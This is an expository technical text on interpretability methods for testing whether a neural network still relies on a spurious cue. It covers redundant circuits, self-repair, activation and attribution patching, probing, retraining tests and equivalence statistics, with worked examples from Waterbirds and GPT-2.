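Suppose two paths each carry a cue signal of 1, and the network adds the signals but caps the sum at 1. Ablating either path alone changes nothing, and ablating both removes the whole effect, just as when a network takes the larger of two heads' values. With the capped sum, even halving both signals changes nothing, because they still add up to 1. The warning sign is that the cue edit has a large effect on the intact network, but no single ablation reduces that effect much.

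The best-studied real case is a circuit in GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads called name movers copy that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the margin of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29. Earlier work identified eight backup heads that make up for the loss. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

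Gong and colleagues look for such backups by comparing each component's ablation effect before and after removing a known set S:

score = (size of the component's effect with S removed) − (size of its effect with S present)

In the example with two paths, let S be path A. Path B then scores 1 − 0 = 1, while a unit that does nothing scores 0. Ablating single components in the intact network cannot distinguish path B from that unit, because ablating either one has no effect there.

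On the GPT-2 circuit, this score ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, chosen to cause similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. The method therefore detects backups for the particular heads removed, rather than a general effect of disturbing the network. The evidence from other circuits is weaker. The scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

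To apply this to a cue, the tester should measure each effect as a change in the margin shift caused by the cue edit. Otherwise the tester may find backups for the core feature instead of backups for the cue.

Another test is to remove the circuit and run the whole search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that handle whether something is alive and found no strong, compact backup. The paper notes that the search could still have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections, or one that only different data would reveal. Some networks do have several carriers. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) found at least two in each of five small, separately trained networks.

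### Self-repair

Redundancy can also come from later components that compensate for an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. Because a transformer adds up its layers' outputs, they could calculate each layer's direct contribution to the top answer and compare it with the effect of ablating that layer.

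In one study, researchers expected ablating a layer to have at least as large an effect as the layer's direct contribution, because ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most layers the effect was smaller. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers, which had been lowering the score of the top answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the drop in that score. Earlier work had suggested that networks learn to compensate this way from dropout, a training method that disables random units, but this model was trained without it.

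Rushing and Nanda found the same self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied widely from word to word and sometimes more than replaced what the ablation had removed. By their rough estimate, normalization alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

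Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components were already opposing the ablated one before anybody intervened. Suppose a path adds 3 to the output and a later component, which reads that path, subtracts 1, so the output is 2. Ablating the path also stops the later component from subtracting, so the output falls to 0. The path's direct contribution was 3, but ablating it changes the output by only 2. It looks as if the network repaired a third of the damage, although no component became active in response to the ablation.

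#### The linear law

To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they found one or two neurons, the core, that accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then set the core to various doses λ and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict. Their law is

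E(λ) = own + γ·λ

where E is the later component's contribution, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is a fixed slope. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. If γ is positive, it is a relay, which passes the signal on. In the example, own = 0 and γ = −1, so the counterweight contributes −1 at λ = +1 and 0 at λ = 0.

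Of the 81 directions tested downstream of the core, mostly single neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at +½ and −½, with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. A backup that stayed off until the core's signal was nearly gone would not fit such a line.

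The evidence supports a gradual response more strongly than a straight-line one. The extra doses lay between the fitted ones, and a quadratic curve predicted their effects more accurately than a line did. Beyond λ = −1, the responses leveled off and the law no longer held. The main experiment covers a single task, and the researchers chose the directions because their weights were linked to words for truth or falsity, so the 52-to-16 split is weak evidence about networks in general.

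In the GPT-2 name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The steepest slope, −0.89, was for a head already known to suppress the answer. The other six slopes were between −0.02 and −0.13. The law also holds only over a narrow range of doses in this circuit. Replacing one of the two core heads with its average put 40% of prompt pairs outside that range, compared with 8% for the other head.

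As a group, the backup heads in this circuit were already active in the intact model. Gong and colleagues measured their combined contribution to the margin as 0.57 before removing the name movers and 1.68 after, with a gradual increase as they removed more of them. They call the backup heads dormant, which seems to contradict this account, but their measurements fit the law. Some individual heads might still switch on only after an ablation, and Ahmad and colleagues don't rule that out.

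#### Telling a counterweight from a backup

The difference between a counterweight and a true backup matters to someone trying to remove a cue. In a network with a true backup, the path could add 3, and the backup would add 1 only when the path is missing. Swapping the cue reverses the sign of every cue signal.

| | Path and counterweight | Path and backup |
|---|---|---|
| Path's direct contribution | 3 | 3 |
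| Output, intact | 2 | 3 |
| Output, path ablated | 0 | 1 |
| Change caused by the ablation | 2 | 2 |
| Shift when the cue is swapped, intact | 4 | 6 |
| Shift when the cue is swapped, path ablated | 0 | 2 |
| Remaining effect | 0% | 33% |

The first and fourth rows are the same for both networks, so comparing the direct contribution with the ablation effect can't distinguish them, but repeating the cue edit on the ablated network can. The repeated edit shows that ablation leaves a third of the cue's effect in the network with the backup but removes the effect in the network with the counterweight, where suspecting a hidden backup would overstate what remains.

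Direct contributions can also overstate how much the intact network relies on the cue. In the first network, the path alone would produce a shift of 6 when the cue is swapped, but the counterweight reduces the actual shift to 4. If a tester ablates the counterweight, thinking it carries the cue, the shift rises to 6, or 150% of the original effect. A remaining effect above 100% is therefore a sign that the ablated component was opposing the cue.

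### What patching one site at a time can miss

Many circuit studies patch one component at a time and use the results to predict what happens when several change together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* shows why these predictions can fail, using two sites where the first site's activity, a, feeds into the second's, b.

Suppose the connection is linear, so b = ma + c. When the tester patches the first site, the second recomputes, and the pair (a, b) stays on that line. When the tester patches the second site, a stays at its original value a₀. Single-site patching therefore visits only two lines. Now add this term to any rule for the output:

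(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The first factor is zero on one line and the second is zero on the other, so the two rules agree on every measurement that changes only one site. They can disagree when both sites change.

The paper calculates how many such terms single-site patching can miss if the output is a polynomial of degree at most 3 in the sites' activities. With two sites, the space of such polynomials has 10 dimensions, one per independent coefficient. Single-site patching can determine 7 of them and misses 3, or 30%. With five sites there are 56 dimensions, and patching can determine 16 and misses 40, or 71%.

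These figures apply to idealized linear connections. If the connection is a normalization step, only terms of degree 5 or higher can go undetected, and if it is softmax, the function that sets attention weights, no polynomial term can. In the 185 tests on trained language models, single-site patching always detected cubic terms at least partly, but joint patching usually showed the predicted interaction much more clearly.

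#### Patching two sites together

The paper's direct test uses four measurements of the output Y:

T = Y(both replaced) − Y(only A replaced) − Y(only B replaced) + Y(neither replaced)

When the tester replaces only A, they hold B at its original output, whereas ordinary patching would let B recompute. If the effects of A and B add, T is zero. In the redundant network with output min(1, A + B), T = 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, and the separate effects add up to less than the joint effect. If the network needs both signals, as with output min(A, B), T = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1. Each ablation then removes the whole effect, so adding the separate effects counts it twice.

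The researchers ran the test on the GPT-2 name circuit, pairing name movers with earlier heads that steer them away from the repeated name. In the median run, T was 2.6% of the name mover's typical effect, measured as a root mean square over the tested states, but the largest T for a single state in a run was typically 17% of that effect. In a replication on 24 new prompts, with the criteria fixed in advance, the average T was small for all eight sentence templates.

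The outputs of these two kinds of head combine almost additively, but that doesn't mean the heads work independently. The test holds the name mover's output fixed, and the earlier heads have their influence mainly by changing that output. The comparison with control heads was also unresolved because most of the control values were too close to numerical noise, so the paper treats the whole result as exploratory. A tester with two suspected cue carriers should run the four measurements on those carriers instead of relying on this result.

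#### The direction of patching

In the redundant network, either path is sufficient but not necessary. Inserting one path's no-cue activity into a run with the cue has an effect of 0, while inserting its cue activity into a run without the cue has an effect of 1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that the difference between these two effects is an interaction between the component and the rest of the network. For the backup heads in GPT-2, this interaction is negative, which explains why the usual test makes them look unimportant.

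They also prove that the interaction is small when the two inputs produce similar activity. On a grammar task where the inputs differed by one word, patching in the two directions gave almost identical rankings of GPT-2's heads, with a correlation of 0.996. On the name task in a larger GPT-2, where the inputs differed more, the correlation was 0.15. By this standard, changing an actor's name in a review is a small edit and replacing an image's whole background is a large one, so people testing image models have more reason to patch in both directions.

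Interactions between components can make a larger ablation less damaging than a smaller one. Replacing the activity of all 144 heads in GPT-2 lowered the margin by 3.7, but replacing the activity of only the 26 heads in the name circuit lowered it by about 4.7. A tester who gradually ablates more components can't assume the cue's effect will fall at every step.

### Estimating patching from gradients

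Patching thousands of components one by one is slow. Attribution patching estimates the results from gradients, much as a gradient map does for pixels. If M is the output and δ is the change that a patch would make to a component's activity, the estimate is

∇M · δ

The gradient estimate of a patch's effect is the slope of the output multiplied by the size of the change, so it is exact only if the slope stays constant. If the output is M = a² and a patch raises a from 1 to 2, the slope at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2, but the true change is 3.

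Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for the curvature:

∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activity. In the example, the extra term is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, which makes the estimate exact. They found that the important curvature comes from the network after the patched component, and that the component's own curvature is almost useless for predicting the error.

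One correction can overshoot if the patch is large. They therefore also divide the patch into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
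| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The corrections help a lot in the first two rows. In the third row, the error stays large even after five steps, and in the last row, a single correction more than doubles the error.

In the redundant network, the output is flat at A = B = 1, so the slope and curvature are both zero. The estimated effect of removing both paths is therefore 0 with or without the correction, although the true change is −1. Dividing the removal into five steps gives an estimate of −0.8, because the later steps reach values of A and B where the output changes.

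Underestimates are the more serious error when searching for the components that carry a cue, because a component that the gradient estimate ranks too low may never be tested. Ranking one too high only leads to an unnecessary patching run. In GPT-2, the gradient estimate for one head in the name circuit was 4.4 times too small and ranked the head 27th instead of 7th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

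Zhang and Wang decide which estimates to check by dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate. In one model, flagging components where this ratio exceeded 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. This threshold flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had such large errors. The tester can then patch the flagged components directly, along with those that rank highest.

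### Different searches find different circuits

Even without these errors, a search may not return the same circuit twice. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five language models for the circuit that copies a word from an earlier sequence. They used five sets of inputs that differed only in how common the words were, and ran three searches for each model and input set, which gave 75 circuits.

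Connections found with one set of words also worked for the others, even though the circuits contained different connections and the circuits for rare words were systematically larger. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The differences between the circuits alone would have suggested that the models processed rare and common words differently. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue in the prompt. The same tests detected separate mechanisms in these transformers, so they could have detected a large enough difference in how the models processed rare and common words.

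A tester who compares circuits from two stages of training could make the same mistake. If the later circuit lacks some of the earlier one's cue components, the network may have stopped using them, or the search may have found an equivalent route. Running the search several times at each stage shows how much the circuits vary by chance.

The way a circuit is scored can also exaggerate how much it explains. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, even those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. For a cue circuit, such a score would suggest that the search had found nearly all of the cue's effect when much of it ran through connections the search had rejected.

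Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the connections that appear in most searches, which is sensible for describing a mechanism. To remove a cue, it is safer to ablate every connection that any search found, since one that appeared only once may belong to an alternative route. This will probably do more damage to the core feature.

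## Testing a claim that the cue has been fully replaced

To test a claim that a Waterbirds classifier no longer uses the background, a tester has to look where the background's influence is most likely to show, then work out how large an influence the tests could have missed.

### An order of work

It makes sense to start with cheap tests that can refute the claim and to run the expensive ones only if it survives.

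1. Write down the claim, including the edit, the range of inputs and the tolerance. For example: "For new photographs with at least half of the bird visible, moving the bird between land and water changes the margin by no more than 0.5."
2. Run conflict inputs, each with a neutral control. If a bird has a margin above 0.5 on a neutral background but gets the wrong label on a conflicting one, the claim is false.
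3. Swap the cue in every test input and record the change in margin, along with the change under a control edit.
4. Ablate the components most likely to carry the cue, singly and together, and repeat the cue edit each time.
5. Run the harder tests: weaken the core evidence, probe for the cue, and retrain the network on data where the cue predicts the label.

The tester should fix the tolerance before seeing any results, since a tolerance chosen afterwards can be made wide enough to pass any result. The control edit sets a lower limit on the tolerance. If moving a gull to another stretch of sea shifts the margin by up to 0.3, nobody can verify a tolerance of 0.2 for moving it to a forest.

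Step 4 is useful even if step 3 shows no shift, because ablation can expose routes whose effects on the output cancel out. Joint ablation is needed because several components may carry the cue redundantly, in which case removing only one may have little effect.

### Weakening the core evidence

The tester can find out how faint a bird has to be before the background decides the label by degrading the bird in steps:

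1. Choose an operation that weakens the bird and leaves the background alone, such as fading the bird towards grey or covering more and more of it.
2. At each level, run the same bird on an agreeing, a neutral and a conflicting background.
3. Find the level at which the label on the conflicting background switches from the bird's to the background's. This is the crossing point.
4. Read the margin on the neutral background at that level.

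In the two-part model of Qiu and colleagues, the margin on a conflict input is the core feature's contribution minus b. At the crossing point this margin is zero, so the core contribution equals b. The margin on a neutral background is the core contribution alone, so step 4 gives an estimate of b. For the network with a = 5 and b = 1.11, if fading reduces the core contribution in proportion:

| Core evidence left | Margin, neutral | Margin, agreeing | Margin, conflicting | Label on the conflict input |
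|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.00 | 6.11 | 3.89 | Bird's |
| 60% | 3.00 | 4.11 | 1.89 | Bird's |
| 30% | 1.50 | 2.61 | 0.39 | Bird's |
| 22% | 1.11 | 2.22 | 0 | Tie |
| 10% | 0.50 | 1.61 | −0.61 | Background's |

The percentage in the first column is a poor way to compare two stages of training. At the crossing point it equals b/a, so it falls from 22% to 11% as a grows from 5 to 10, although b hardly changes. The neutral margin at the crossing point is about 1.1 at both stages. A tester who sees only labels can estimate b/a but not b itself.

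If the contributions are additive, an ordinary cue edit gives the same value of b with less work. The test is worth the effort because real networks may not be additive. For example, a network might use the background only when the bird is unclear. Swapping the background would then have almost no effect on images with clear birds and a larger effect as the bird becomes less clear, so the claim of full replacement would hold only for clear birds.

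Fading the bird away completely can't show strong reliance on the background, because even b = 0.01 decides the label when no core evidence is left. Faded birds also look unnatural, so the tester should run the same images through a network trained on images in which bird and background are unrelated, to measure how much the labels change for other reasons.

### Cue information that is stored but unused

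A probe can show whether a network that passes all these tests still encodes the background, but its accuracy needs a baseline.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained some networks to judge entailment using only past-tense sentences, so that tense couldn't help. They trained others on the same number of ordinary sentences, in which tense varied, then probed both groups for tense. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate for those trained only on the past tense and 82.9% accurate for the others. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. Starting an ordinary network of the same type from random vectors lowered probe accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

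A pretrained image classifier probably encodes the difference between sea and forest before it trains on Waterbirds. The right baseline is therefore a network with the same pretraining, fine-tuned on data where bird and background are unrelated. If a probe predicts the background equally well from both networks, training on the correlated data added no background information that this probe can detect.

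The probe may also succeed by memorizing. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) reviews two checks for this. One trains a second probe on arbitrary labels and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's. The other measures how much information it takes to describe the labels with the probe's help. In one comparison, accuracy was 97.5% on real labels and 91.9% on arbitrary ones, but the arbitrary labels took more than five times as much information to describe.

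To test whether the network uses the information that the probe decodes, Elazar and colleagues use amnesic probing, which removes a property from the network's activity and measures the effect on the network's own task. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions. If removing the background directions shifts the margins no more than removing random ones, the network probably stores the cue but doesn't use it. However, a later layer could still use information about the cue in a form that the probe cannot decode.

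The features a probe uses may also differ from those that drive the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They separated the model's activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

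Ablating features from both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Ablating features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. Yet the probe-only features had the largest effect on the probe's reading. An intervention can therefore greatly reduce a probe's reading of a cue while changing few of the network's answers.

A fall in probe accuracy doesn't prove erasure either. *BiasFlow* (2026) reports a training penalty meant to suppress gender in a network that classifies hair color from face photographs. The penalty lowered the accuracy of a linear probe for gender, but the probe could still recover gender. Probe accuracy also fell for several other attributes, so the penalty had removed information about more than gender.

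### How quickly the cue comes back

A retraining test measures how easily a network can start using the cue again. The tester trains the network on data where the cue predicts the label, adjusting either every layer or only the last few, and repeats the cue edit at short intervals. Almost any network will eventually learn a useful cue, so the tester has to compare the result with that of a network with the same design, pretraining and core accuracy whose earlier training data never linked the cue to the label.

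*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) distinguishes whether fine-tuning can make a model use a property from whether the model already uses it. Full replacement is a claim about the network as it stands, so quick relearning of the cue during fine-tuning doesn't refute it, though it does count against a claim that the mechanism was removed.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, made this comparison with small language models that write stories. They trained models to write plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop, then retrained them to include twists again. The control model had seen no twists in pretraining. One of the suppressed models started retraining at the same level as the control:

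| Share of stories with a twist, by retraining step | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, then suppressed | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never learned | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The difference was visible early but had disappeared by step 3,000, so a tester who checked only at the end would have missed it. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests each is based on only about 16 stories. That is too few for any single difference to be reliable, but all six suppressed models were ahead of the control at both 30 and 300 steps.

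#### When probes and retraining disagree

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested whether these methods can distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. Kaleem taught language models the birthplaces of invented people, then trained some of them to stop giving the answers while freezing their lower layers, so the facts were still present in those layers. Other models never learned the birthplaces. Probes and retraining could separate the two groups, but questions about the birthplaces couldn't.

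The two methods gave conflicting results for models treated with standard techniques for removing knowledge. In one model treated with RMU, a probe found the right birthplace 10% of the time, the same as in a control model that never learned it. But when Kaleem retrained the treated model on half of the people, its answers about the other half improved much more than the control's. The gain for a randomly chosen person was larger in the treated model than in the control 82% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

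For a second technique, NPO, this figure was only 58% to 61% in the same language model. With 48 people, that is less than two standard errors above 50%. Kaleem also ran the retraining test on only one never-taught model, so the normal variation between such models is unknown.

Testing on people left out of the retraining is a useful precaution, because one invented person's birthplace gives no information about another's. The same design would work for a cue with many values. If a different watermark had accompanied each of ten classes, the tester could retrain on five of the pairs and test the other five. A network that had never learned the pairs would have no basis for matching the remaining watermarks to their classes.

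The recovery also has to be specific to the cue. In the autoencoder of Samanta and colleagues, one intervention reactivated a silenced output, but the output responded more strongly to a different feature than to the one it was supposed to detect. In a bird classifier, a higher landbird score on every background would be a similar false recovery. The tester should count a recovery only if the difference in score between backgrounds grows.

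#### What the speed of return depends on

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on English and French, then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100. It recovered immediately if they reintroduced French soon afterwards, but it relearned French much less readily once its internal representation of the language had deteriorated.

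In a related experiment with an artificial grammar, the output changed after a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the internal representation decayed after a time proportional to 1/η². A learning rate ten times lower therefore makes the first delay ten times longer and the second a hundred times longer. Much of a typical fine-tuning run may fall after the output has changed but before the representation has decayed.

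Reliance on a spurious cue may last even longer than the model's French did, because a cue that still predicts the label continues to reduce the training loss, whereas training on English-only data did not reward keeping French.

The outcome also varies between tasks. *UNO* (2025) compares generative models that had supposedly forgotten some data with control models trained without it. After brief retraining, the treated models recovered less than the controls on handwritten digits and more on photographs of faces. Recovering less also means that a model differs from one that never learned the data. Kaleem similarly found that, before retraining, the treated models gave the correct birthplace a far lower probability than models that had never learned it. A network trained hard against a cue might likewise give too low a probability to the label that the cue once predicted, so the tolerance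 has to apply in both directions.

In *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022), social biases returned when researchers fine-tuned debiased language models on new tasks, but bias also increased in models that had not been debiased. Both kinds of model may have learned the bias from the new data. Without a control model that never had the bias, the experiment can't show how much of the return came from what debiasing had left behind.

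### Separating the cue from a weakened core

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) vary which data each part of a network is trained on to separate errors caused by the cue from errors caused by a weakened core feature. "Clean" data have no link between cue and label, while in "skewed" data the two nearly always agree. On small photographs watermarked with a digit, a ResNet-18 misclassified 4.3% of clean test images after clean training and 25.3% after skewed training, an excess error of 21 percentage points.

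They divided each network into six blocks of layers and calculated two quantities for each block:

cue encoding = error(all blocks skewed) − error(this block clean, the rest skewed)

core forgetting = error(this block skewed, the rest clean) − error(all blocks clean)

Cue encoding is the error the network would have avoided if this block had learned from clean data. Core forgetting is the error this block causes even when the other blocks learned from clean data, which doesn't reward following the cue. Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute core forgetting to lost information about the core feature. Subtracting either quantity from the excess gives the part due to the other blocks.

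Blocks normally adapt to one another as they learn, so attaching a new block to a finished network would be an unfair test. Tsoy and Konstantinov instead trained two networks in parallel from the same starting weights. At each step, one learned from a clean batch and the other from the skewed version of the same images. The networks shared some blocks, but only one network's training updated them. The other network's remaining blocks adapted to the shared blocks while learning from that network's own data.

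These are the results for the watermark task, as percentages of the excess error:

| Network | Cue encoding, largest block | Cue encoding, sum of six blocks | Core forgetting, largest block | Core forgetting, sum of six blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti (a vision transformer) | 49% | 151% | 1% | 3% |
| ResNet-18 | 66% | 144% | 5% | 11% |
| VGG-11 | 53% | 108% | 10% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 76% | 136% | 2% | 3% |

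No single block accounts for the shortcut. Training one block on clean data could remove up to 76% of the excess error, but training one block on skewed data added at most 10% of it. A shortcut that needs several blocks at once would produce this pattern. Except in VGG-11, the encoding shares add up to reliably more than 100%, because removing the contribution of any one necessary block prevents some of the same errors, which are therefore counted more than once.

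Training only the last layer of a ResNet-18 on clean data removed 76% of the excess on the watermark task and 67% on Waterbirds. Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute the rest to the earlier blocks having lost core information. Retraining the last layer can therefore leave conflict errors even if the output no longer follows the cue.

These experiments changed how networks learned, so they don't predict exactly what ablation would do to a trained network. But they are a good reason to ablate components at several depths together. The important depths also varied with the task. Networks encoded the watermark in earlier layers than they encoded gender in photographs of faces.

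### What a run of clean results can establish

If the true flip rate is p, the chance of no flips in n independent edits is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest flip rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 edits this is 0.3%. When n is large, 3/n is a close approximation. The same formula applies to training runs if n is the number of independently trained networks and p is the share of runs that produce a network relying on the cue.

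| Tests or runs, all clean | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Three clean runs are very weak evidence for a training method, since nearly two-thirds of its runs could still produce a network that relies on the cue. Running more edits on the same three networks wouldn't help, because Liao and Liang found differences between seeds.

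The edits also have to be independent. A thousand images made from 50 birds and 20 backgrounds may provide little more information than 50 separate birds, and with n = 50 the bound is 5.8%. The bound applies only to the kind of inputs the tester sampled.

A small number of runs also limits significance tests. When Zhang and colleagues compared patched counterexamples with ordinary extra training, the counterexamples did better with all five seeds, giving p = 0.03125. This is (1/2)⁵, the smallest p-value their one-sided test can produce with five pairs. With four seeds, the p-value could not have fallen below the usual 5% threshold, however large the effect.

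### Why a non-significant effect isn't evidence of no effect

An ordinary significance test assumes that the effect is zero, so a nonsignificant result can mean either that the effect is zero or that there are too few data to detect it. An equivalence test assumes that the effect is at least as large as the tolerance and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. At the 5% level, the test rejects it if the 90% confidence interval for the average effect lies entirely within the tolerance.

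Take two hypothetical studies with a tolerance of ±0.5, in which the shifts of individual birds have a standard deviation of 1.34:

| | 20 pairs | 2,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in margin | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.12 to 0.92 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Significantly different from zero? | No | Yes |
| Average shown to be within ±0.5? | No | Yes |

The first study found no significant effect but couldn't rule out a shift of 0.9. The second found a significant effect but showed that the average effect is too small to matter under the stated tolerance.

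Even the second study doesn't establish full replacement, because large shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. If the shifts are normally distributed, about 71% of the birds had shifts of more than 0.5 in either direction. The control edit would show how much of this is a side effect of editing. To support full replacement, the tester should count the pairs outside the tolerance. If none of 1,000 independent pairs fall outside the tolerance, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of inputs from that range do.

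A measure can also be too coarse to detect an effect. Truong studied how small networks responded to a brief change in their training and chose to measure loss instead of accuracy. At the time of measurement, accuracy was below 1% for 61% of the saved networks and above 99% for another 14%, so most differences in accuracy would have been zero even if the networks had responded. Similarly, a conflict accuracy near 100% may not show whether a network still relies slightly on the cue.

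A positive control can show that a test is too weak. The tester trains a copy of the network until a very large set of edits shows that the background shifts the copy's margin by about 0.5, then checks whether the planned test detects that shift. Truong used a positive control to check a null result on a different question, whether internal measurements could match networks that would respond alike. The test detected a planted signal only when that signal was substantially larger than the corresponding one in the real measurements. Truong concludes that low sensitivity is unlikely to explain the null result, but it seems a real effect could still have been too small for the test to find.

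### Interpreting combinations of results

In this table, "control" means a network that never learned the link between cue and label. A claim of full replacement also requires that the individual margin shifts stay within the tolerance and that there are enough pairs to support the stated bound.

| Result pattern | Likely explanation | Next test | Strongest claim allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect conflict accuracy, but cue edits shift the margin beyond the tolerance | The core feature outvotes the cue | Weaken the core evidence | The cue decides none of the tested answers |
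| Low accuracy on both conflict inputs and neutral controls, with no margin shift | The core feature is weak | Test more pairs against the tolerance | Full replacement over the tested range, by a network that does the task poorly |
| No shift for clear inputs, but a growing shift as the core evidence fades | The network uses the cue as a fallback | Measure the shift at each level of core evidence | Full replacement for clear inputs only |
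| Average shift near zero, but many pairs outside the tolerance | Opposite shifts, or side effects of the edit | Control edits | The average effect is small |
| Non-significant shift with a wide confidence interval | Too few inputs | Test more independent pairs | None about the size of the effect |
| Cue edits shift the margin, but no single ablation reduces the shift | Redundant carriers | Ablate components together | The cue decides none of the tested answers, if no labels flip |
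| No shift in the intact network, but one appears after an ablation | Routes that cancel | Ablate the routes separately and together | Full replacement over the tested range, but not mechanism removal |
| No shift, but a probe reads the cue better than in the control | The cue is stored but unused | Remove the directions the probe reads, then retrain | Full replacement over the tested range |
| Probe accuracy matches the control, but reliance returns faster | A trace that the probe misses | More flexible probes and more control networks | Full replacement over the tested range |
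| One network matches the control on every test | The mechanism is gone, or too weak to detect | Positive controls, then more training runs | Full replacement in this network over the tested range, with no mechanism detected |
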